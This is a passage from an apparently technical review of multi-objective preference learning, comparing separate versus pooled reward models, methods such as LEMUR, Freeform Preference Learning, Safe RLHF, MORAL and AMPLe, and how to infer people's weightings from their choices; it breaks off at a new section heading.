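A person who doesn't know what a safety weight of 0.7 means can still say which of two clips shows the faster car and which shows the safer one. If the designer asks these as separate questions and fits a separate score to the answers to each, the person answering doesn't have to balance speed against safety, because that happens later, when someone combines the scores.

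A designer can also train a separate reward model for each person instead of each objective, using that person's choices between clips. Each person still weighs speed against safety, but by their own standards and without assigning numbers. Adikari and colleagues argue that mixing experts' answers with other people's would dilute the experts' judgments. For example, an untrained operator can tell whether a robot put an object in the right place, but judging long-term wear takes an expert.

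### What pooling does to disagreement

The usual alternative is to pool everyone's answers into one dataset and fit one reward model, which treats disagreement as noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about the ideal case, with unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score. In that case, the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the option to a randomly chosen alternative. Pooling therefore applies a voting rule, usually without anyone having decided to use it.

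The Borda rule favours options that few people strongly object to. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with summaries of different lengths. A third of readers score long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third score short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The rest score medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But a medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, so the pooled model ranks it first.

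The ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the data. In another of their examples, raising one option's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although no one's preferences change. Shirali and colleagues checked 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and found that a different mix of alternatives could change the ranking in 20% of them. In reinforcement learning, the alternatives are clips the agent has produced, so they change as it learns.

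Collecting more anonymous labels doesn't solve this. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can learn the ranking by average reward without some information about who gave which answer. For example, suppose a third of people prefer clip A by 6 points and the rest prefer clip B by 1 point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 51% of the comparisons. A also wins 51% if a third prefer B by 6 points and the rest prefer A by 1.19. The average reward favours A in the first population and B in the second, but the labels look the same.

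The practical effect of pooling varies. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained reward models on their choices. Although pooling is wrong in principle, the pooled model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on answers that all three types shared raised agreement to 93.9%. The authors suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type and then averaging, which requires more training and storage.

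### One reward model per person

LEMUR, the method of Adikari and colleagues, also gives each overseer a separate reward model, but does not average them into a single reward. It has three stages:

1. **Explore.** The agent spends 50,000 to 100,000 steps looking for unfamiliar states, as in *PEBBLE*, before anyone answers a query.
2. **Learn the rewards.** In each session, every overseer answers 200 to 500 queries, depending on the task. Each reward model trains only on its own overseer's labels and shares no parameters with the others.
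3. **Train the policies.** Six policies train together, each with a different balance between the overseers. They share one buffer of past experience, and after each session the program relabels it with one score per overseer. During training, an optimisation method called Pareto simulated annealing adjusts the six balances to spread the policies along the front.

The second and third stages alternate until training ends. But every clip comes from the exploration stage, so the overseers never compare clips of the trained agent.

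### Three sets of weights

LEMUR uses weights for three purposes, which are easy to confuse because the number of objectives, $d$, can differ from the number of overseers, $m$. In one task, a one-legged robot has three objectives (speed, jump height and energy use) and two overseers.

- The **profile** $\boldsymbol\omega_j$ says how overseer $j$ balances the $d$ objectives. It stays fixed.
- The **query weight** $\boldsymbol\omega^{(n)}$ is the weighting that the overseer applies in one particular query. The program draws it at random from near the profile.
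- The **policy weight** $\mathbf w_i$ says how policy $i$ balances the $m$ overseers. LEMUR never learns it from anyone's answers.

If $\hat{\mathbf R}_j$ is the reward vector learned from overseer $j$, with one component per objective, then policy $i$ trains on

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}\; \boldsymbol\omega_j^\top \hat{\mathbf R}_j(s,a)$$

The inner product turns the objectives into one score for each overseer, and the sum combines the overseers.

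Using only the profile as the query weight would leave the separate components undetermined, as in the earlier example of two clip differences with the same log-odds. LEMUR therefore draws each query's weight from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one, with parameters $\kappa\boldsymbol\omega_j$ and $\kappa = 30$. For a profile of (0.6, 0.4), the weight on speed averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so about two-thirds of queries put between 0.51 and 0.69 on speed. A larger $\kappa$ would keep the query weights closer to the profile, and in the limit the model would become an ordinary reward model for that person.

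Weightings this close together give poor estimates of the separate components, but LEMUR needs only the score at the profile, where the errors tend to cancel. For the clips whose true difference is (2, −1), if sampling error raises the estimated log-odds by 0.1 at a speed weight of 0.69 and lowers it by 0.1 at 0.51, the solution becomes (2.44, −1.67). Both components are far from their true values, but at the profile of (0.6, 0.4), the estimated and true differences are both 0.80. Adikari and colleagues suggest that varying the weights helps because the extra constraints act as a regulariser, which discourages overfitting, though they don't claim to have established this.

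The query weight brings back the difficulty that separate reward models were supposed to remove, because an overseer has to answer as someone who puts 0.57 on speed in one query and 0.66 in the next. A script can do this easily. The more relevant result for people comes from a variant without profiles or query weights, in which Adikari and colleagues replaced each weighted model with three ordinary networks that output a single score. On the simulated running robot, this variant's policies still improved steadily for both overseers, although returns were somewhat lower and varied more between runs.

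### How LEMUR compared

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR with two scripted overseers on four simulated tasks, running every method with five random seeds. They compared it with five baselines:

- **Naive** pools all the labels, fits one reward model and trains one policy.
- **Utilitarian** fits separate reward models and trains one policy on their average.
- **MORAL** gets its rewards from demonstrations and uses comparisons only for the weights.
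- **Pb-MORL** assumes a single consistent overseer in the version by Mu and colleagues, so Adikari and colleagues adapted it by pooling both overseers' labels.
- **FPbRL** trains one policy on a welfare formula that favours whichever overseer is worse off.

On all four tasks, LEMUR came closest to the reference, an oracle trained on the overseers' true rewards. Naive and Utilitarian made almost no progress on any task. MORAL improved on the hopping task and then declined, possibly because its learned rewards stay fixed while the policy changes.

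The comparison with Pb-MORL is much closer when the measures cover the whole set of policies. The table shows both hypervolume and sparsity, which is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring policies along the front. Lower sparsity means more even coverage, but a set that has collapsed to nearly one point can also score low, so sparsity is only meaningful alongside hypervolume.

| Task | Objectives | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, Pb-MORL | Sparsity, LEMUR | Sparsity, Pb-MORL |
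|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander | progress to pad, two fuel costs, landing | 11,000 ± 348 | 10,900 ± 574 | 3.1 ± 2.7 | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
| MO-Hopper | speed, jump height, energy | 3.67m ± 0.28m | 2.27m ± 0.03m | 250 ± 6 | 1,068 ± 355 |
| MO-Cheetah | speed, control effort | 48.6m ± 1.3m | 49.0m ± 1.2m | 3,002 ± 1,581 | 4,129 ± 2,826 |
| MO-MetaWorld | closing a drawer, control effort | 2.40m ± 0.97m | 3.03m ± 2.25m | 429 ± 423 | 3,814 ± 3,619 |

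On MO-Hopper, LEMUR's hypervolume is 62% higher than Pb-MORL's. On the other three tasks the difference is within one standard deviation, and Pb-MORL has the higher average on two of them. LEMUR's sparsity is lower on all four tasks, but the gap is clear only on MO-Hopper. The reward models follow a similar pattern. The rank correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.95 for LEMUR and 0.51 for Pb-MORL on MO-Hopper, and 0.71 and 0.70 on MO-Cheetah.

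LEMUR's learning curves look better partly because of the scoring. For each overseer, Adikari and colleagues record the best recent return from any of the six policies. The two overseers' best returns can come from different policies, so high curves for both don't show that any one policy suits both. This is a fair test if each person can use their own policy, but it puts single-policy baselines at a disadvantage. Pb-MORL also had six policies, so it didn't have this disadvantage. A separate check on MO-Cheetah compared the methods on their best single compromise, with two-thirds of the weight given to the worse-off overseer. LEMUR scored 4,886 and Pb-MORL 3,313.

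### Did pooling cause the failures?

The MO-Cheetah task gives reason to doubt Adikari and colleagues' explanation that Naive and Utilitarian fail because they merge conflicting signals. The two overseers' profiles give speed weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so each of LEMUR's six policies trains on a mixture that gives speed a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Utilitarian trains on the average, 0.5, which is in the middle of that range. A reward so close to the ones LEMUR uses shouldn't by itself stop an agent from learning. It may matter more that Utilitarian trains only one policy. When Adikari and colleagues stopped LEMUR's policies from sharing experience, performance fell further than when they removed relabelling or the exploration stage.

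The case against pooled labels has a similar problem. The two scripted overseers weight the same hidden reward vector differently, so their labels don't conflict if the model knows the weights behind each one. According to the paper, Naive and Pb-MORL both used weighted models of this kind, so conflicting labels alone can't explain why they did worse. The theorems on Borda scores and anonymous labels are better evidence against pooling. Real people may also disagree about what counts as safe, not just how much safety matters. Separate models can represent disagreement about what counts as safe and a shared reward vector can't, but the scripted overseers in these tests didn't disagree in that way.

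The conflicts were also mild. Both MO-LunarLander profiles give progress towards the pad a weight of 0.6 and differ only in which engine's fuel matters more, although the paper describes one overseer as wanting precise landings and the other as wanting to save fuel. Adikari and colleagues did test stronger conflicts on MO-Cheetah, up to profiles of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and LEMUR achieved over 90% of the oracle's improvement in return over a random policy.

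LEMUR also held up fairly well on MO-Cheetah when the researchers flipped up to 15% of the labels at random, while Pb-MORL got worse. With three and four overseers, LEMUR stayed close to the oracle. The paper presents this as scaling to more objectives, but MO-Cheetah has only two, speed and effort, and the extra overseers just weight them differently. The result is better evidence that LEMUR can handle more people than that it can handle more objectives.

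It would take less work to train one policy per person and blend the two networks afterwards. Adikari and colleagues tried this on MO-Cheetah by averaging the networks' parameters. A blend weighted 80% toward the first overseer's policy earned that overseer about 2,330, but an even blend earned only about 820.

### Letting people name the qualities

LEMUR treats people separately but still asks each of them for an overall choice. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), an annotator instead watches two complete robot runs side by side and compares them on one quality at a time, such as speed, hygiene or carefulness. The researchers can fix the list of qualities in advance or let annotators type their own.

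If people choose their own words, a separate model for each quality becomes impractical, because one person writes "speed" and another writes "fast". Torne and colleagues therefore train a single reward model that takes the name of the quality as an input. They start from a model already trained on images and text, which can recognise that the two words mean much the same. For a run $\tau$ with observations $o_1,\dots,o_T$ and a quality named $l$, the score is

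$$r(\tau, l) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(o_{1:t}, l), \qquad P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_i,l) - r(\tau_j,l))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to one quality at a time. The network $g$ receives everything up to step $t$, so the score can depend on what happened earlier in the run. The loss sums the errors over all the qualities the annotator judged for that pair. If the annotator calls two runs equal on some quality, Torne and colleagues drop that label.

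They also avoid adding the scores together to train the policy. Instead, they score every recorded run on each quality, rescale the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and write them into the robot's instruction. The instruction for one run might ask for toast on the plate with speed 0.5 and hygiene −2.1. The policy then learns to reproduce the actions of that run by maximising

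$$\sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\; l_1, r(\tau,l_1),\; \dots,\; l_K, r(\tau,l_K)\big)$$

The policy learns from many such examples what fast runs and unhygienic runs look like. At test time, the user asks for high scores. The researchers can then record new runs, collect more comparisons and repeat the process.

Training a policy this way requires no weight vector. In principle, this method can also reach trade-offs that no weighted sum selects, such as the earlier compromise policy, which scores (1.5, 1.5). A user could request those scores directly, as long as the recorded runs include some with similar scores.

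### Results on a real robot

Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm, running each method 20 times per task. They compared it with plain imitation of the demonstrations, with imitation that also included the robot's own successful runs, and with two versions of training on overall preferences, one using the same number of pairs as their method and the other roughly the same number of labels. Both versions trained the policy in the same way, by putting the score in the instruction.

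| Success rate | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation with successful runs | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, same labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

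The average is 38 percentage points above the best baseline, and a shortage of labels doesn't explain why overall preferences did so badly. (For folding shorts, matching the number of labels would have cost too much, so the overall-preference baseline had 1,336 pairwise labels, against 239 pairs labelled on up to ten qualities each.) Annotators asked which run is better overall may answer inconsistently from one pair to the next when the runs have different flaws. In the toast task, for example, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper in one run, which is unhygienic, and uses the spatula but drops the toast in another.

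However, the cube task exaggerates the gain. It tests whether the robot puts a cube in whichever of three bowls the user names, but a single score for overall quality gives the user no way to specify a bowl, so the baselines performed close to chance. Without this task, the gain is still large, at 33 points.

In one simulated task, the robot had to put two objects in the right boxes in the right order. The method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for overall preferences with matched labels, a difference within the margin of error. Torne and colleagues also averaged the scores from their own multi-quality reward model and trained a policy to favour runs with high averages. That policy succeeded only 18% of the time. On this task, how the policy used the scores mattered much more than whether people answered one question or several.

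In the other simulated task, the robot put a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast runs to the left peg but only slow ones to the right. After training, the robot reached the right peg in 253 steps on average, compared with about 390 for the overall-preference baselines. It had combined the speed of the fast left-peg runs with the destination of the slow right-peg runs. The same policy could switch to the left peg when the requested scores changed.

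Only part of this evidence is "freeform." The researchers set the list of qualities in advance for three of the four real tasks. Annotators chose their own only in the toast task, where 295 pairs produced about 1,477 labels under 41 different names. The policy's instructions used five qualities, so a person or program still had to condense the list.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Researchers training language models had already tried asking about each objective separately. Refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful, so asking whether a refusal is better overall than an answer mixes two judgements. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers compare answers separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Agreement between workers was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, compared with 61.7% when they gave one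 overall preference.

Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons. They used the safe and unsafe marks to set a zero point for cost, which comparisons alone can't provide, so that costs above zero mean unsafe and costs below zero mean safe. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost under a limit. The penalty on cost rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once it complies, so the weight on safety adjusts during training. In their tests, this method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) later collected split and overall labels for the same answers, and the split labels produced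 better models.

Much of the later work changed the limit or removed the cost model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF (2025), which requires the model to meet the limit with high confidence, and RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and sets the trade-off while the model generates text. SafeDPO needs no cost model. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO swaps the winner and loser of a pair when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that fitting two models gives two chances to get the reward wrong.

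*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a problem with forcing people to compare answers on any single objective. When two answers are both harmless, people must still label one as more harmful. The paper gives an example of a safe answer that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as clearly unsafe. Letting people answer "equal" would help.

These results may not carry over fully to robots, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less than speed and collision avoidance do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a language model trained on helpfulness alone was still more harmless than the model it started from in 60.7% of comparisons.

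### Combining the scores afterwards

The designer has to combine the scores from separate questions, and the labels provide little information about how to do so. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how consistently people choose. Suppose people pick the same clip as faster 95% of the time, but agree on the safer clip only 73% of the time. The fitted gaps are 2.9 for speed and 1.0 for safety. Speed gets the larger gap because it is easier to see, regardless of its importance. Even with equal weights, speed would usually decide the outcome. Similarly, with one reward model per person, people who answer more consistently get more influence unless the designer rescales their scores.

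Stating the weights in the query avoids this problem, because the weights at which an overseer switches from one clip to the other set an exchange rate between the objectives. Torne and colleagues rescale scores so that 1 means one standard deviation above the average recorded run. This gives the user a readable unit, but it doesn't determine how much speed is worth giving up for hygiene, and the unit changes as new runs enter the data.

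The missing zero point also causes problems. Suppose two people score option X at 4 and 1, and option Y at 2 and 2. A designer who wants to protect the worse-off person picks Y. Now add 5 to all of the second person's scores, which changes none of their comparisons. X becomes 4 and 6, Y becomes 2 and 7, and the same rule picks X. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums (plus a constant) give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Adikari and colleagues trained LEMUR on a formula favouring the worse-off overseer and got similar returns on MO-Cheetah. With learned rewards, however, who counts as worse off depends partly on a zero that the labels don't determine. One way to set the zero is to ask an extra question, such as Safe RLHF's "is this answer safe?"

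Even when scores are comparable, someone still has to choose the trade-off. LEMUR's users pick one of six policies, which works for private cars but not for a shared warehouse robot. Freeform Preference Learning needs target scores, and if a user asks for more speed and care than any recorded run showed, the policy has little data to guide it. Torne and colleagues list choosing targets automatically as future work. In Safe RLHF, someone sets the limit on harm. Shirali and colleagues call how to combine people's rewards a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Unlike pooling, these methods make the choice explicit and let people revise it without collecting new labels.

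Asking about one objective or one person at a time generally requires more labels. LEMUR's default on MO-Cheetah is 3,900 labels per overseer, so four overseers would give 15,600. But asking about five objectives separately takes about as many labels as using stated weights, since separating the objectives with stated weights requires at least five different weightings. Either approach needs about five labels per pair. Asking "which is faster?" is equivalent to using a weighting of (1, 0), but annotators don't have to do any arithmetic. They can also answer several such questions after watching a pair once.

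No similar saving is available for people. A system with a million users can't have a million reward models, each with thousands of labels. Grouping users into types, as Shirali and colleagues do, reduces the number of models, but the designer has to know each person's type. Their partial correction for pooled labels needs only pairs of answers known to come from the same person.

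## Asking for an overall choice and inferring the person's weighting

Even with a separate reward for each objective, somebody still has to decide how much each one counts. The designer can simply ask a person "which do you prefer?" and infer the weights from the answers. The person then doesn't have to apply a stated weighting or judge each objective, such as speed or safety, separately.

The main argument for this approach is that it leaves very little to learn. A reward network can have tens of thousands of parameters, but a weighting of three objectives has only two free numbers, because the first two weights determine the third. A few dozen answers may therefore be enough. Knowing the rewards also removes the ambiguity about whether scores or weights explain an overall choice, because only the weights can still vary.

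Engineers can write the rewards by hand or learn them from demonstrations. For text, they can use existing models that score qualities such as helpfulness. A language model can also write the reward code.

### From answers to weights

A common method gives every possible weighting a probability and updates it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\mathbf w \mid q_1,\dots,q_n) \propto p(\mathbf w)\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(q_t \mid \mathbf w)$$

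Here $p(\mathbf w)$ is the probability of a weighting before the person gives any answers, and $p(q_t \mid \mathbf w)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that someone with weights $\mathbf w$ would give the $t$-th answer. A weighting becomes more probable if it made the actual answers likely.

In the earlier example, clip A is ahead of clip B by 2 on speed and behind by 1 on safety. Suppose the person's speed weight is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely before the choice, and the person picks A.

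| Speed weight | Prior | Chance of picking A | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all three. The average speed weight rises from 0.50 to 0.57. One answer doesn't change the average much, because even a person with a speed weight of 0.2 would pick A 40% of the time.

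The person then sees another pair, in which clip C is ahead of clip D by 1 on speed but behind by 2 on safety, and picks D. The probabilities become 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so the middle weighting is now the most likely. If we had assumed that the person never errs, only the middle weighting would remain, because picking A would have ruled out 0.2 and picking D would have ruled out 0.8.

The size of the rewards matters because it determines how reliable the person is assumed to be. If every score were ten times larger, the first answer alone would give probabilities of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, and a single mistaken answer could almost eliminate the right weighting.

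The choice of units for each objective causes fewer problems here than when the query states the weights. If an engineer converts speed from metres per second to kilometres per hour, the fitted weight on speed falls to compensate, and the agent should drive in much the same way.

### Rewards from demonstrations

In *MORAL*, Peschl and colleagues learned one reward from each expert's demonstrations. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an agent's while the agent learns to imitate the expert. The learned reward comes from the classifier. The designer can add a handwritten reward for the main task. All the rewards then stay fixed.

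The second stage learns only the weights. The agent trains on the rewards, combined using the average weighting under the current probabilities. The program picks two of the agent's recent runs by a rule called volume removal, and one person compares them. The program then updates the probabilities, which changes the average weighting, and the agent trains again. This produces a single policy for that person without training one for every weighting.

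Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL on small grid worlds with scripted answers. In one world, the agent could fight a fire or escort six lost people to safety. The reward for fighting the fire was handwritten, and the reward for helping people was learned from 50 demonstrations. The scripted overseer preferred whichever run saved more people and used time spent on the fire to break ties. After 10 answers, the agent consistently saved everyone but neglected the fire. After 25, it saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 on the fire. An agent trained with a single reward model, learned from 1,000 comparisons using the method of Christiano and colleagues, saved 5.62 people but scored only 12.3 on the fire.

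The contrast between 25 and 1,000 answers exaggerates MORAL's advantage, because MORAL also had the demonstrations and the fire reward, while the other method had to learn everything from comparisons. Still, the result shows that the weights can be learned from few answers once the rewards exist.

In a larger world, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles. With 25 answers per run, it mostly matched the ratio the overseer wanted, such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned. In a separate test with 50 queries, it matched the ratio much less closely when the overseer answered 10% of them at random.

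### One policy for many people

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained the policy before asking anyone about weights. The policy takes the weights as an input and received a new random weighting in every training episode. It controlled a robot looking for objects in simulated houses, with handwritten rewards for saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. The researchers then froze the policy, so a new user needs only a new set of five weights, whereas MORAL has to train the agent again for each person.

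People compared either two runs or two groups of runs. The policy produced each group under a single weighting, so a person might see several runs by a cautious robot next to several by a hasty one. One run can look cautious by chance, but a whole group is less likely to.

Hwang and colleagues collected people's answers for five scenarios, each with one or two priority objectives. They compared the fitted weights with weights that experts chose, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions match exactly.

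| What people compared | Answers | Runs watched | Similarity to experts' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs | 20 | 40 | 0.36 |
| Two runs | 50 | 100 | 0.36 |
| Two runs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Two groups of two | 5 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Two groups of two | 10 | 40 | 0.79 |
| Two groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.94 |
| Two groups of five | 2 | 20 | 0.72 |
| Two groups of five | 4 | 40 | 0.68 |
| Two groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.86 |

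The results for 20 and 50 ordinary comparisons are very poor. With five objectives, guessing equal weights gives a similarity of at least 0.45, whatever the true weights are, so fitting to 50 answers did worse than guessing equal weights. The fitted weights also scored 0.8 on a measure of concentration, which is the ordinary Gini index when one of five objectives has all the weight. The fit seems to have settled on a single objective, often the wrong one.

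Group comparisons did much better than ordinary pairs, even when people watched the same number of runs. But grouping may not be the whole reason, because Hwang and colleagues also inferred the weights differently. With ordinary pairs, they chose the weights that maximised the Bradley-Terry likelihood, while with groups they used each answer to rule out part of the range of weightings.

### Why more answers may not help

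*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) identifies a problem with the usual Bradley-Terry update that could explain these poor fits. It proves that with randomly chosen pairs, the estimated weights may never converge to the person's true weights, however many answers they give. The estimate can drift towards putting all the weight on one objective.

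Suppose a person with a speed weight of 0.3 never makes a mistake. In one pair, the first clip is ahead by 4 on speed and behind by 1 on safety, and the person picks it. In another, the first clip is ahead by 0.2 on speed and behind by 0.2 on safety, and the person picks the second. The first choice shows that the speed weight is above 0.2 and the second shows that it is below 0.5, but the Bradley-Terry model fits the two choices best with a speed weight of 0.82.

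This happens because the model gives the two options in the close pair nearly equal probability, so predicting that choice wrongly barely worsens the fit. Raising the speed weight makes the easy choice more certain under the model, which improves the fit by more than that. Asking both questions a thousand times would give the same estimate. The model assumes that people make some mistakes on close pairs, and this person makes none. Because the weights must sum to one, the scores can't all be scaled up to represent a more reliable person.

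Oh and colleagues' method, AMPLe, ignores the size of the difference. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every weighting that agrees with the answer by $1-\gamma$, and every weighting that disagrees by $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a small number. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the choice of A over B in the earlier table would give probabilities of 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44. No weighting's probability drops to zero, so the estimate can recover from a wrong answer. Oh and colleagues proved that AMPLe converges to the true weights, but not how quickly.

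They tested it on text from language models, using existing reward models to score qualities such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. When both methods selected pairs at random, simulated users preferred the response based on the new update 59% of the time. When AMPLe also selected the pairs, this rose to 82%. In a summarising task with four objectives scored by GPT-4, the estimate converged within 20 answers for users who made no mistakes and within 40 for noisier users.

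Oh and colleagues acknowledge that AMPLe assumes a person's weights are the same in every context. That was true of the simulated users, but a real person may want jokes in casual conversation and not in medical advice.

### Comparing whole policies

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) proposed comparing whole policies, because one better run doesn't show that a policy is better on average. It describes each policy by a short list of possible runs and their probabilities. For example, a road route might take 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. With $k$ objectives, a list of at most $k+1$ runs can match the policy's expected value on every objective exactly. A small random sample of runs might not, because it could leave out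 a rare crash.

The method infers the person's weights from how they compare a policy with a gamble. The earlier fast policy is worth (4, 0) on speed and safety, and the safe one is worth (0, 4). A person with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 values them at 1.2 and 2.8, so they choose the safe policy in the first comparison. They then choose between the fast policy for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of the safe policy and a 50% chance of doing nothing. The gamble is worth 1.4 to them, so they choose it.

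The program then changes the probability by binary search. At 25% and 37.5%, the gamble is worth less than the fast policy. At 43.75%, it is worth 1.225, and a person who can't detect differences below 0.05 says they can't tell the two apart. The fast policy is therefore worth about 0.4375 times as much as the safe one, which gives a speed weight of 0.304 after five comparisons, close to the true weight of 0.3. With more objectives, the program repeats the search for other policies and solves a set of linear equations.

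If $\epsilon$ is the smallest difference in value the person can detect, the method needs

$$O\!\left(k \log \frac{k}{\epsilon}\right)$$

comparisons, where $O$ leaves out constant factors. The number of questions therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. The resulting policy falls short of the person's best policy by at most $O(k^{13/6}\epsilon^{1/3})$, provided the designer sets a threshold in advance that depends on $\epsilon$. Without that threshold, the bound can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

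The cube root makes the guarantee weak. To halve the bound, the person would have to detect differences eight times smaller. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because $\epsilon$ depends on how small a difference the person can detect. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The program knows exactly how the environment works and what each objective's reward is.
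- The person values policies by a weighted sum with fixed, non-negative weights.
- The person always answers correctly when the difference exceeds $\epsilon$, and otherwise calls the policies indistinguishable.
- Rewards are never negative, and a "do nothing" policy scores zero on every objective.

The last assumption fails in the driving example, because a car that stays at home is perfectly safe. The assumption that every answer is correct is also strong, since one wrong answer can send the binary search in the wrong direction.

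### Asking while the policies are still changing

Shao and colleagues can compute the value of any policy in advance. In larger tasks, the policies have to be trained first, and training good policies for weightings nobody wants is expensive. *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, instead learns what the person wants during training. Li and Guo (2024) described an earlier version in a preprint with the same title:

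1. **Start.** The program trains several policies in parallel under evenly spaced weightings, without asking anyone. Li and Guo found that asking at the very beginning didn't work, probably because the early policies were too poor to compare usefully.
2. **Ask.** The person compares two policies and can say that neither is better. Each round has only one question.
3. **Fit.** A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how much the person likes a policy from its return on each objective, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.
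4. **Steer.** The program shifts the training weights towards the policies with the highest predicted scores, trains further and asks again.

The Gaussian process isn't restricted to weighted sums, so it could represent a person who prefers the compromise worth (1.5, 1.5) to both the fast and the safe policy. But the standard version trains each policy on a weighted sum, so the search might never produce that compromise. The framework allows other formulas, which could solve this problem.

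Researchers tested the 2026 version on a simulated four-legged robot, seven other robot tasks and the design of an electricity microgrid. On the four-legged robot, it produced more natural and energy-efficient running gaits than existing methods, including one described as "running like a dog." Overall choices suit this task because people can recognise a natural gait without knowing how to define it. However, the method can only produce that gait if some balance of the existing objectives leads to it.

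Someone also has to supply those objectives. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration*, a short paper at AAAI 2026, Liu, Kong and Zhang used a language model to write a reward function for each objective. Their method then fits the weights to human preference data and adjusts the policy, with an extra term in the update to keep the policy close to the Pareto front.

On two simulated robot tasks, opening a window and unlocking a door, the policy's final success rate was close to that of a policy trained with an expert's reward. It also learned faster than a policy trained with the Text2Reward method. On a cabinet-opening task, it did better than the policy trained with the expert's reward. These results suggest that a language model can write useful rewards for common robot tasks. But Liu and colleagues mainly measured whether the robot completed the task, which doesn't show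 whether the fitted weights matched the trade-off people wanted.

### When an objective is missing

If the person cares about something that none of the rewards measures, all the methods that fit weights will attribute their choices to the wrong objectives.

Suppose a passenger puts 0.4 of the weight on speed, 0.3 on safety and 0.3 on comfort, but the model includes only speed and safety. Clip A scores 2 higher than clip B on speed, but 1 lower on safety and 3 lower on comfort because the car brakes sharply. The weighted difference is −0.4, so the passenger picks A only 40% of the time. Without comfort, the model can reproduce this only with a weight of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on safety. If faster clips are always less comfortable in this way, more answers will increase the model's confidence that the passenger cares four times as much about safety as about speed, when the passenger actually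 cares more about speed. The agent will drive too slowly, and its reward still won't directly favor smooth braking.

If comfort varies independently of speed and safety, the damage is smaller, because the unexplained choices act more like random noise. If a person keeps rejecting clips that the model rates as both faster and safer, no set of non-negative weights can explain those choices, which is a sign to the designer that a reward is probably missing or wrong.

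Peschl and colleagues showed that this limitation can be useful. In one test, MORAL learned rewards from two experts who both avoided breaking vases. A scripted overseer then gave 25 answers, always preferring the run that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because no weighting of the two rewards favoured breaking them. The limitation therefore protects against a malicious overseer if every reward encourages safe behaviour, but it also prevents an honest overseer from adding a missing concern. When the researchers included a handwritten delivery reward that ignored vases, policies that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases.

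Adding objectives makes it less likely that an important one is missing. The fit can give an irrelevant objective a weight near zero, but each extra weight is another number to learn from the answers.

### When a reward is wrong

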